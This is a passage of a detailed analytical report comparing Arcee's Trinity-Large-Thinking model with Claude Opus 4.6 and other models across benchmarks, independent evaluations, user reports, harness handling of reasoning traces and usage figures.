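| Benchmark | Base model | Preview | Thinking | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.9 | 63.3 | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| AIME 2025 | not reported | 24.4 | 96.3 | 99.8 |

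Trinity's gap to Opus halved on GPQA-Diamond and more than halved on MMLU-Pro between Preview and Thinking. This fast improvement suggests that more training would have helped further, although a model's first reasoning version often brings a large gain that later training can't repeat. Arcee's rivals have not published comparable figures for post-training, so nobody can say how much less post-training Trinity had.

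### Fewer active parameters

Trinity's small number of active parameters could limit how much work it does on a hard problem. But coding scores don't follow this number. Wizwand lists parameter counts and mini-SWE-agent scores for several open-weight models, to which the table adds Trinity:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
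| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 | 3 | 71.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 230 | 10 | 70.4 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 398 | 13 | 63.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 | 32 | 70.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 70.8 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about 8 points higher than Trinity with less than a quarter of the active parameters. Alibaba built it for coding, which suggests that what a company trains a model for matters more than the number of active parameters. Sirovatka and colleagues found that Trinity's base model was competitive with GLM-4.5's base model, which uses about 2.5 times as many active parameters. Having few active parameters may have lowered Trinity's coding score somewhat, but it can't be the main reason for the gap.

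### Practice that resembled the agent tests

Arcee AI trained Trinity on agent tasks and could also closely observe how people used Preview in OpenClaw, PinchBench's harness. Atkins wrote that Preview was the most used American open model in OpenRouter's OpenClaw collection, and that feedback from early users helped shape the final version. At least some of this probably made Trinity better at the kind of work PinchBench tests.

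That would be a legitimate way to improve a product for OpenClaw users, and it would also explain why the gains did not reach science questions. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar effect in another small model. After training on precise instructions, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on a general chat test fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Arcee has not published its practice tasks, so any claim about how closely they resembled τ²-bench or PinchBench is a guess. Resemblance alone also does not guarantee a good score, which weakens the explanation. Trinity came last on SWE-bench Verified even though Arcee's coding sessions resembled that benchmark.

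### Easy tests hide differences

Differences between the tests may explain part of the uneven pattern. Scores on PinchBench, τ²-bench Telecom and AIME 2025 were already close to the maximum when Arcee released Trinity, so even a much stronger model could lead by only a few points. SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond left room for Opus to lead by more.

Vals AI's SWE-bench results show this within a single benchmark, because they group tasks by how long a human programmer would need. Devstral 2 is a useful stand-in for Trinity because its total score there was almost the same, at 62.8%. On tasks of under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 solved 90% and Devstral 2 solved 80%. On tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, Opus solved 75% and Devstral 2 solved 56%. If Trinity follows the same pattern, it would look close to Opus on short tasks and fall behind on longer ones, whether or not they involved code.

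This is an inference from another model's scores, and Arcee has not published Trinity's results by difficulty. But it would fit Trinity's 5.8% on the much harder Banking test, which involves tools and customer service, areas where Trinity otherwise did well. A mixture of this effect and Arcee's training priorities fits the scores best of the explanations considered here.

### Is SWE-bench an agent test?

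SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark by the ordinary definition, since the model works in a loop with a tool. Bjarnason and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark for agentic coding. Their 60,000 attempts contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt, which made them longer than most PinchBench tasks. Arcee left this result out of the "agentic" highlights on its model card, though a company that advertises a model for long agent runs should expect buyers to look at it.

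One argument against counting SWE-bench Verified as an agent benchmark is that its tasks may be hard for reasons other than the agent loop. A model can search the code, run commands and keep track of its work well, then fail because it doesn't understand a flaw in Django, the project that nearly half the tasks come from. The tasks also involve no customer to talk to, no company policy to follow and only one tool.

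That argument limits how far the coding result applies to other work, but coding is still an agent task. Writing and repairing software is one of the main uses of agents, and Arcee's model card lists code generation among the jobs Trinity can do in OpenClaw. The Decoder's headline about agent tasks therefore needs at least the words "outside coding" to match Arcee's table.

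## What did independent evaluators find?

Outside evaluators got roughly the same scores for Trinity-Large-Thinking as Arcee did on the tests they both ran. But the model did much worse on some tests that were not in Arcee's launch table. Its weakest result was on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Trinity completed 16, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52, and the three Chinese models each completed between 36 and 44.

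Most of these results come from two companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. Each runs many models through the same tests and set-up, so their comparisons avoid the mixed sources that weaken Arcee's table. Vals AI focuses on finance, law and software work. According to its *About Vals*, it keeps many of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. This protects its tests on contracts and court cases, but not Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are public.

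### Trinity's results at Vals AI

Vals AI combines several tests into one score, the Vals Index, and weights each sector by its share of the US economy. According to the change log in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), the index included five tests in April 2026: CorpFin and Finance Agent for finance, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 for coding, and CaseLaw for law.

Trinity scored 42.6% on the index, with a standard error of 1.9 points, and ranked 35th of 40 models. Vals AI's page for Trinity doesn't date the ranking, which must be from about April. The same page ranks Trinity among 47 models on CaseLaw, a list that had grown to 54 by its last update on 4 May.

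Opus's score on the April index is harder to establish. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* shows an accuracy of 75.21% at the top, which looks like the counterpart to Trinity's 42.6%. It is actually the plain average of the 12 tests listed below it, several of which Trinity never took. The individual tests allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 | Trinity | Trinity's rank |
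|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw (4 May) | 62.1 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 29th of 54 |
| CorpFin (12 August) | 67.0 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 68.3 | 54.7 | 96th of 134 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (4 June) | 58.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 61st of 67 |

Vals AI ran Trinity on Arcee's own service, so a badly configured outside host can't explain the low scores. Vals AI set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.3, below the 0.45 to 0.6 that Arcee's model card now recommends. A low temperature can make a reasoning model more likely to repeat itself, but nobody has published a test of how much the setting matters for Trinity.

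### Contracts and court cases

Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tests how well models understand credit agreements, the contracts under which large companies borrow from banks. These contracts often run to more than 200 pages. The test has 858 questions about 43 agreements. Examples include who the borrower's lawyers are and how much cash the company must keep available. Questions like the second are harder because the answer depends on a definition elsewhere in the contract.

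Each model answers every question three times, once with only the relevant pages, once with about 80 pages that include them, and once with as much of the contract as the model can accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers.

Trinity came last of the five models, 6.5 points behind MiniMax-M2.7 and 12.4 behind Opus. With so many questions, the standard error of Trinity's score is only about 1 point, so both gaps are probably real. Trinity used about 76,000 tokens per question, almost the same as Opus and more than GLM-5 or MiniMax-M2.7, so a lack of text doesn't explain the gaps. It had the relevant passages but got the answer wrong more often than the other models.

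Trinity also scored 33% on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents, according to Design for Online. It can find planted facts in very long texts, as Arcee showed with the base model, but this test involves combining facts, which is harder.

Trinity's best result at Vals AI was on *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions about recent Canadian court decisions, such as which of several cases is the best precedent for a situation. Trinity scored within a point of Kimi-K2.5, about 4 points behind Opus and 5 ahead of GLM-5.

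The order of models on CaseLaw is odd, though. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came third, while the much newer GPT-5.5 came seventh and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came 42nd. The test may therefore depend heavily on a narrow skill, such as quoting the right excerpt without adding anything, so Trinity's good result is weak evidence of its wider ability.

In both tests, the model receives the documents and writes an answer, so neither is an agent test. They are relevant because many agents spend much of their time reading long documents, and because the questions were private.

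### Terminal-Bench 2.0

In Terminal-Bench, the model works through the command line of an isolated computer. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives the example of training a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes, score at least 0.62 on unseen reviews, and be saved under a given name. Other tasks involve system administration and software engineering.

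A model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every hidden check. For example, a classifier that scores 0.70 but is too large at 160 megabytes gets no credit. Vals AI gave each model one attempt per task, with a time limit, in a harness called Terminus 2.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 0.38 million | 14 min 58 s |
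| GLM-5 | 44 | 0.54 million | 14 min 36 s |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42 | 1.07 million | 13 min 59 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36 | 0.79 million | 12 min 36 s |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 16 | 2.70 million | 16 min 55 s |

Trinity's score has a standard error of about 4 points. It is 22 points from its nearest rival, Kimi-K2.5, which is more than three standard errors of the difference. The gap to Opus is about six standard errors. Trinity already ranked 47th of 52 in April, so newer competitors don't explain its low rank.

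Trinity used about seven times as many tokens per task as Opus, and only two of the 67 models used more. Most of these tokens were probably earlier parts of the conversation that Trinity reread at each step. A high count therefore suggests many steps, long command outputs, or both. It doesn't always mean failure, since Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used 2.47 million tokens per task and completed 60 tasks.

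The result is also relevant to Atkins's claim that Trinity was, "on many axes", the strongest open model from outside China, because two other American open-weight models completed more of the command-line tasks. Trinity completed 16, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, a far smaller model, completed 35 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B completed 17. Trinity scored highest of the three on court cases, with 57.9% compared with 52.6% for Gemma and 48.8% for gpt-oss-120B.

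### Why Trinity did so much worse than on PinchBench

Second place on PinchBench and 61st on Terminal-Bench are hard to reconcile, since both test agents. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. PinchBench gives partial credit, while Terminal-Bench requires every check to pass. Suppose that a model passes each check with probability *p* and that a task has *m* independent checks:

average score with partial credit = *p*

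average score when every check must pass = *p*ᵐ

If *p* is 0.919, which is Trinity's PinchBench score, the second formula gives 43% for tasks with ten checks and 18% for tasks with twenty. A model can therefore score high under one rule and low under the other. For Opus, which scored 0.933 on PinchBench, the formula gives 50% and 25%. The stricter rule would thus produce a gap of about 7 points between the two models, but the actual gap was 40 points.

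Most of the gap must therefore come from the tasks themselves. PinchBench's tasks were short and left the best models little room to outscore the rest, while Terminal-Bench's are much longer. Trinity's low score on SWE-bench Verified had already shown a weakness in coding, but not one this large. The table below shows every other model that scored between 60% and 67% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's results and also appears in its Terminal-Bench 2.0 list. Trinity's SWE-bench Verified score comes from Arcee.

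| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 64.4 | 24.7 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 63.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 62.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60.8 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2 | 37.1 |

The six other models completed 27 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks on average, and the weakest two completed 22. Opus completed 36 more tasks than Trinity. Judging by these other models, Trinity's ordinary weakness in coding would account for about 25 of those tasks. The other 11 could be due to bad luck, a mismatch with the harness, or a SWE-bench score inflated by Arcee's set-up.

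The harness is a plausible cause. Terminus 2 is designed for commands written in JSON, a strict text format for structured data, but it doesn't force the model to use that format. If the JSON is missing or invalid, the harness sends a warning and the model tries again, which uses up time. Arcee trained Trinity on structured tool calls. Terminus 2 may also have dropped the reasoning traces, which Arcee advises against in its model card. This explanation is a guess, because Vals AI doesn't say whether the harness kept the traces or how many retries each model needed.

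Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness with its Terminal-Bench Hard test. Design for Online reports that Trinity scored 22.7%, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 led the test in February. A single faulty run at Vals AI is therefore unlikely to fully explain the weakness, though the same problem with traces could have affected both evaluators.

### Faulty tasks and single attempts

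Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed errors in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Opus 4.6's score rose the most among the models the developers retested, by 12.1% in Claude Code.

The faults can't have lowered Trinity's score enough to change the comparison. Even if all 28 faulty tasks were impossible for Trinity and its 16 successes came from the other 61, its success rate on those 61 would be 26%, still well below the 40% that Kimi-K2.5 reached on all 89 tasks. Since Opus gained from the repairs, a rerun on the repaired tasks might widen its lead over Trinity.

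Running each task only once is also a weakness. Vals AI warns that its margins of error leave out the randomness in a model's output. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a recorded success can be trusted. They checked whether the grading supported it, whether the agent had visibly done the work, whether its report of the work was true, and whether it would succeed again. Only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench met their standard, mainly because results changed when they repeated the task.

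Trinity solved 16 of the 89 tasks, but it could easily have solved 12 or 20 in another run. This variation affects totals much less than individual tasks, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. It could change the order of models that are a few points apart, but it is too small to explain a difference of 36 tasks.

### Artificial Analysis's indexes

Artificial Analysis has published two very different overall scores for Trinity. In May 2026, Design for Online reproduced an Intelligence Index of 31.9, but by the autumn the score on Artificial Analysis's own page was 11. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests, not because Trinity had become worse.

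Artificial Analysis didn't replace τ²-bench Telecom until June, so the May and February scores very probably come from the same version, 4.0, and can be compared. On that version, Dataconomy gives Opus 4.6 a score of 53, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GLM-5 a score of 50, the highest of any open-weight model at the time and ahead of Kimi-K2.5. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-4.7, had scored 42, so Trinity was about 10 points behind that model too.

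Trinity's score of 31.9 is close to the median of 31 that Dataconomy reports for reasoning models in roughly Opus's price range. Trinity was therefore about as capable as a typical model in that range, and Arcee charged far less for it.

Design for Online also lists two narrower scores, a Coding Index of 27.2 and an Agentic Index of 56.4. The second looks more impressive, since GLM-5 scored 63 and ranked third of all models on the Agentic Index in February. But Trinity's 56.4 is exactly the average of two of its results:

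(90.1 + 22.7) / 2 = 56.4

The first number is Trinity's score on τ²-bench Telecom and the second is its score on Terminal-Bench Hard. If the index was the average of the two, it combined a test on which many models had near-perfect scores with one on which Trinity did badly, and neither fact was visible in the result. The match could be a coincidence. GLM-5's score doesn't fit the same formula very well, because with 98% on Telecom it would need only 28% on Terminal-Bench Hard to average 63, and it scored much higher than that on Vals AI's version of the test. GLM-5's index may have included a third test, in which case the 7-point gap between the models means little.

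The Coding Index is a similar blend. Trinity scored 36.1% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Weighting SciCode at one-third and Terminal-Bench Hard at two-thirds gives a combined score of 27.2.

The autumn score of 11 comes from version 4.3.2, which has ten tests and drops Telecom, GPQA-Diamond and IFBench. The replacements include Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) and AA-Briefcase (longer office projects). Trinity's 5.8% on the τ³-Bench Banking test had already suggested that it would do poorly on tasks this difficult.

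One of the ten is GDPval-AA, which covers office work such as preparing presentations and analysing data. Models work in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's harness, with access to the web and a command line. Each model receives an Elo rating, which rises when its work beats that of other models. Opus 4.6 led this test in February. By late April, Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) had GPT-5.5 first at 1777 and Opus 4.7 third at 1753. For its charts, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 1753 would count as about 63%. Trinity's result is part of its total of 11, and its score on office work can't be worked out from that total.

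The index has changed again since then. Version 5.0 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. One model's score of 26 on that version and Trinity's 11 on version 4.3.2 don't show which model is better, or by how much.

### How far outside scores agree with Arcee's

The low ranks might suggest that Arcee had exaggerated its results. The tests that both Arcee and Artificial Analysis ran on Trinity don't support that:

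| Benchmark | Arcee | Artificial Analysis | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 94.7 | 90.1 | −4.6 | 3.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.3 | 75.2 | −1.1 | 4.3 |
| IFBench | 52.3 | 56.3 | +4.0 | 4.1 |

The standard errors assume one run by each tester. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. They average about half a point, and one favours Trinity. Arcee seems to have measured its model honestly, at least on these benchmarks.

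The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. SWE-bench Verified was the only test of command-line work in Arcee's table. Companies commonly publish the results that suit their products. But Trinity completed fewer than half as many terminal tasks as Kimi-K2.5, which a buyer who saw only the launch table would not have expected.

Independent evaluators have still not checked important parts of the table. Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified list does not include Trinity, and neither Vals AI nor Artificial Analysis used PinchBench or τ²-bench Airline in its index.

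Artificial Analysis did confirm one practical advantage for Trinity, its speed. It measured Trinity at 347 tokens per second in the autumn, while Dataconomy's copy of its earlier results lists Opus 4.6 at 49. These figures are from different dates, and a service's speed depends on its servers and how busy they are. Design for Online's figure for Trinity in May was only 131. Faster output also doesn't guarantee that a task finishes sooner. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Trinity took two minutes longer per task than Opus.

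### Against the models of late 2026

Opus 4.6 is no longer the model to beat. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that Anthropic now suggests Opus 5.5 for most work and lists Opus 4.6 as a legacy model, which it may retire from 5 February 2027. Vals AI's results show how quickly the later versions moved ahead:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CorpFin |
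|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | not listed | 73.2 |

The gains were largest in agent work. On contract questions, Opus hardly changed until version 5. Opus 5.5 isn't on these lists, but Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked it first on the repaired Terminal-Bench, with 87.6% as of 1 October. Smaller models also improved. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 86.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 8 points more than Opus 4.6 and nearly 23 more than Arcee had reported for Trinity.

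The current Vals Index has eight tests in four sectors. Vals AI averages the tests within each sector, then combines the four averages with weights of 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding, 1.2 for legal work and 0.5 for tax. These weights are roughly the sectors' percentage shares of US GDP.

Opus 5.5 averaged 71.8% in finance, 74.7% in coding, 29.9% in legal work and 44.5% in tax, which gives an index of 68.7%. Finance and coding make up almost nine-tenths of the weight, so the weak legal score hardly shows. These were the scores of some leading models and the Chinese companies' newer models on 25 November 2026:

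| Model | Vals Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 66.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 58.4 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 51.8 |

Neither Trinity nor Opus 4.6 is on the list. Trinity's 42.6% from April can't be compared with the scores there, such as Beam 1.0's 41.6%, because Vals AI has replaced all five of the April tests with harder tests or newer versions. Models that scored well on the old index would score lower on this one. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis still listed Trinity-Large-Thinking as Arcee's only current model. By then, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax had all replaced their models from Arcee's launch table.

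## What did users report?

Few of the early public comments on Trinity-Large-Thinking included measurements. The clearest result came from Nick Lothian, who runs a benchmark of database questions. The model got 16 of 25 right, one fewer than Trinity-Large-Preview. Other commenters liked the model's price and American origin. Some poor results may come from a harness that mistakenly drops the model's reasoning traces, which can make an agent stop halfway through a task without any error message.

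### A test of 25 database questions

Lothian posted the result on 2 April 2026, the day after the release, in a 17-comment discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Lothian's benchmark tests SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Lothian calls the benchmark agentic, which normally means that the model can run a query, read the result or error message, and correct itself before it answers.

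The table gives the scores from Lothian's comment. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between each model's score and Trinity's, assuming one run per model.

| Model | Correct answers out of 25 | Gap to Trinity | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 23 | +7 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 21 | +5 | 3.0 |
| Trinity-Large-Preview | 17 | +1 | 3.3 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 16 | | |
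| Nemotron-3-Nano (base model) | 12 | −4 | 3.5 |

Only the seven-question gap to Qwen is large enough to mean much. Two equally good models would differ by that much less than one time in twenty, though this figure slightly overstates the evidence because Lothian picked Qwen from a longer list as an example of a model that does well. Trinity's five-question gap to Nemotron-Cascade-2, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, could be chance.

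Lothian concluded that the new release was "probably the same model as the preview", or at least no better as an agent. It was not the same model, since Arcee had trained it for two more months and its score on competition mathematics had risen from 24% to 96%. Lothian could be right that it was no better as an agent, but 25 questions are too few to show this. The 95% range for the change from Preview to Thinking runs from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 22, so the test could easily have missed a substantial improvement.

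Another commenter looked up Claude Opus 4.6 in Lothian's results and found it two points ahead of Qwen 3.5 35B, a model small enough to run on the commenter's laptop. The commenter didn't give the scores, so the discussion doesn't show how far Opus was ahead of Trinity. Qwen also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggests that the test doesn't separate strong models well.

To explain Trinity's result, Lothian also wrote that models that do well at agent tasks have usually trained on very large amounts of text or had heavy post-training for reasoning. Nemotron-Cascade-2 illustrates the second point, as it scored nine points more than the base model Lothian compared it with. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. It fits the view that Trinity needed more post-training, but doesn't test it.

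### Praise and other reactions

The praise in the same discussion was mostly for the model's openness, American origin and price. One user, gslepak, congratulated Arcee on "one of the first high-performing fully open weight American models", though others objected that Meta's Llama 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 had come earlier. Another, jauntywundrkind, called the price "crazy affordable". One commenter thought Trinity scored about as well as Kimi-K2.5 while being cheaper and faster. The comparison of scores is fair for Arcee's agent results but too generous for coding and science. None of these users described giving Trinity a task of their own.

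On Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, a user called LagOps started a discussion thread about the model titled "Impressed by the model". Another user, rdsm, asked how to send the reasoning trace back to the model along with its answer, which is the main practical difficulty. A third, RiddleHe, submitted an average result of $32,667 on YC-Bench, a benchmark scored in dollars. Arcee's model card now displays that figure, but without other models' results it is little help in judging Trinity's relative ability.

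The harshest result came from MEO Advisors, a consultancy that ranked Trinity last of 22 models on its private test. Trinity answered 26 of 151 questions correctly, and none in the state tracking category. Because the questions are private, model developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check them. The zero in state tracking may also point to a fault in the set-up, such as a limit that cut off long answers. The result is weak evidence, though it agrees with the low ranks that Vals AI reported.

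### Votes on chat answers

Arena, formerly called LMArena, collects votes from a much larger group of people. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If model A has rating *R*ₐ and model B has rating *R*ᵦ, the chance that a voter prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

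Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Trinity joined the text and coding leaderboards on 1 May. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, reproduces its result for creative writing, one category of the text leaderboard:

| Model | Leaderboard | Date | Rating | Rank | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
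| Trinity-Large-Thinking | Creative writing | 22 October 2026 | 1,308 | 215th of 416 | 1,299 to 1,318 | 4,735 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | All text | 18 November 2026 | 1,503 | 7th of 422 | not shown | not shown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All text | 18 November 2026 | 1,497 | 12th of 422 | not shown | not shown |

The Opus ratings come from Arena (2026). If all three ratings were on the same scale, voters would prefer Opus's answer to Trinity's about three times in four. The ratings are only roughly comparable, because one covers creative writing and the others cover every kind of request. Trinity's rating also lacks the correction Arena can make for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. Opus's lead of almost 200 points is still much larger than the 9-point margin of error on Trinity's rating.

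Trinity's place near the middle of the text leaderboard is less impressive than it looks, since the leaderboard includes many models from 2023 and 2024. LLM Reference needs some care as a source because it lists Trinity's GPQA-Diamond score as 89.2. In Arcee's launch table, that is Opus's score, and Trinity's is 76.3. LLM Reference's Arena entry is more trustworthy because it cites the exact data file behind the rating.

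From 12 May, Arena also counted votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted to have users compare answers from two models. These chats tend to involve longer and harder requests. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It corrected the ratings for both biases.

Votes like these measure which answer people prefer to read, and Arena describes the text leaderboard as a test of "everyday chat". The Claude models' ratings show that these votes are a poor guide to agent performance. In November, the high-effort version of Opus 4.6 was rated two points above that of its successor, Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 had completed 10 percentage points more of Vals AI's Terminal-Bench tasks. Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agent sessions on 4 June, but its log of later additions through October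 doesn't include Trinity.

### How dropped reasoning traces break an agent

In its instructions for Trinity, Arcee repeatedly states that the harness must send the model's earlier reasoning back on every pass. A Hacker News commenter joked about how often Arcee repeats this. Arcee AI's *Reasoning Traces*, a guide for developers, describes how this works. Trinity writes its reasoning between two markers, followed by any text for the user and any tool call. A server program such as vLLM, which many companies use to run open-weight models, then splits the output into separate fields for reasoning, content and tool calls.

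The harness has to save all three fields and add the tool's result. Before the next pass, a script called a chat template joins the saved messages into one text and puts the markers back around the old trace, so the model's input includes its earlier plan.

Arcee's model card gives the example of a user who wants a flight from San Francisco to New York next Tuesday for less than $300. Suppose the user also wants the baggage rules for the cheapest flight. The agent needs two tool calls, one to search for flights and one to look up the details. The table compares a correct harness with one that drops the traces, in a case where the fault occurs.

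| Stage | Harness keeps the trace | Harness drops the trace |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | The model works out the date in its trace, then calls the flight search | The same |
| Saving the reply | The harness saves the trace, the content and the tool call, then adds the search results | The harness saves only the content and the tool call, then adds the search results |
| Second pass, input | The model receives the request, its own trace, its first call and the results | The model receives the request, its first call and the results, without the trace |
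| Second pass, output | The model writes a new trace, then a separate call to look up the flight's details | The model writes the second call inside its trace, and the tool-call field stays empty |
| Next action | The harness runs the call and continues until the model answers | The harness finds no tool call, treats the reply as the final answer and stops |

In the faulty case, the model may have chosen the right function and flight, but the harness never runs the call. The user gets a blank or incomplete reply, and a benchmark counts the task as failed. The harness detects no error, because an empty tool-call field is also the normal sign that an agent has finished.

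Arcee writes that simple tasks may work without the traces and that the problems arise on complex tasks with many steps. It doesn't explain why a missing trace has this effect. A likely reason is that Trinity was trained on conversations that included its traces, so a history without them differs from its training data. Arcee also hasn't published scores with and without the traces, so the size of the effect is unknown.

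A developer who tries to keep the reasoning traces can still drop them by accident, because the name of the field that holds them varies. Arcee's own service returns and accepts the trace in a field named "reasoning_content", but Arcee AI warns that some versions of vLLM read only a field named "reasoning" and ignore the other. vLLM's guide to running the model, *arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-Thinking*, uses "reasoning".

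The sample code on Arcee's model card uses the longer name with a vLLM server on the developer's own machine. On an affected version, someone who copied that code would lose every trace. The code has other problems too:

- It can send back an empty content field as "null", although the text above it recommends an empty string because "null" can lead to malformed tool calls.
- It limits each pass to 1,000 tokens, which a long trace could use up before the model makes its call.
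- It sets the temperature to 0, although the card recommends 0.45 to 0.6.

As with Trinity, developers have to send back the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to preserve it between turns, according to an automated answer on vLLM's forum (*can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*).

### What this means for low scores

If the harness for Lothian's SQL test discards traces, that could have lowered Trinity-Large-Thinking's score. Preview doesn't write traces, so it wouldn't have been affected in the same way, and the test could hide a real improvement over Preview. Lothian doesn't mention how the test handles traces.

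The same doubt applies to Terminal-Bench and other multi-step tests. But Trinity also did poorly on GPQA-Diamond and Vals AI's contract questions, where the model reads a prompt and answers once, so faulty harnesses can't explain all of its weak results.

PinchBench may have avoided the problem. According to Arcee's model card, OpenClaw keeps the model's full replies between steps, although the user still has to make sure the reasoning field reaches the server. That could be one reason Trinity did better in OpenClaw than in some other harnesses.

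Testers could settle much of this from their own logs by counting the replies in which the tool-call field is empty but the trace contains a function call. If there were many, the score would reflect the harness as much as the model, and a rerun with the traces restored would show how much the harness had lowered the score. The cause matters less to someone choosing a model, because a company that can't control how its software stores messages would get the lower performance either way.

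### How much people used it

NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for Trinity's training, reported in a promotional case study that Trinity-Large-Preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, or about 56 billion a day. NVIDIA also reported that the model ranked fourth in the world in OpenRouter's OpenClaw collection. But Preview was free, and Design for Online still listed it at zero cost at the end of May.

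For Trinity-Large-Thinking, NVIDIA reports 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw in less than three weeks. That is about 4 billion a day in total, roughly a fourteenth of Preview's daily total. The comparison is biased against Thinking because the Preview figure covers all of OpenRouter, while the Thinking figures cover only two products. NVIDIA also describes one model's tokens as "served" and the other's as "generated", which may be different counts.

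These figures don't show how many people were willing to pay for Trinity-Large-Thinking, because NVIDIA doesn't separate free use from paid use. Kilo gave the model away for a limited time after launch, and by May Design for Online had recorded a free version alongside the paid one.

Token counts also make the number of tasks look larger than it was, because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. Trinity used 2.7 million tokens per task on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench test. At that rate, 80.8 billion tokens would cover only about 30,000 tasks, if the count includes reread text. Most everyday tasks are much shorter, so the real number was probably higher. Token usage is also a poor measure of quality, because an agent that takes unnecessary steps uses more tokens than an efficient one.

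In the same case study, NVIDIA writes that Preview's release revealed gaps in using tools over several turns, staying coherent and following instructions during long agent runs. Those are among the most important skills for an agent, yet people sent the model trillions of tokens. The heavy use does show that many people found a free model good enough to try.

Downloads were modest. Arcee's model card showed 3,978 downloads of Trinity-Large-Thinking in the month to early September 2026, and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page showed 501 monthly downloads in July. These figures don't measure the number of users, because one company can download a model once and serve thousands of people, and an automated system can download the same files repeatedly. Few people could run Trinity at home because of the memory it needs.

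By late 2026 the model was becoming harder to get through online services. Enterprise DNA, which tracks model catalogues, last saw it on OpenRouter on 18 October and could not find it there on 24 October, though no source had confirmed that it had been retired. LLM Reference still lists OpenRouter as a provider, but records that Vercel, another company that resells access to models, retired its Trinity service on 2 November. Companies that had downloaded the weights could still use them.

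## How much cheaper was it for the same work?

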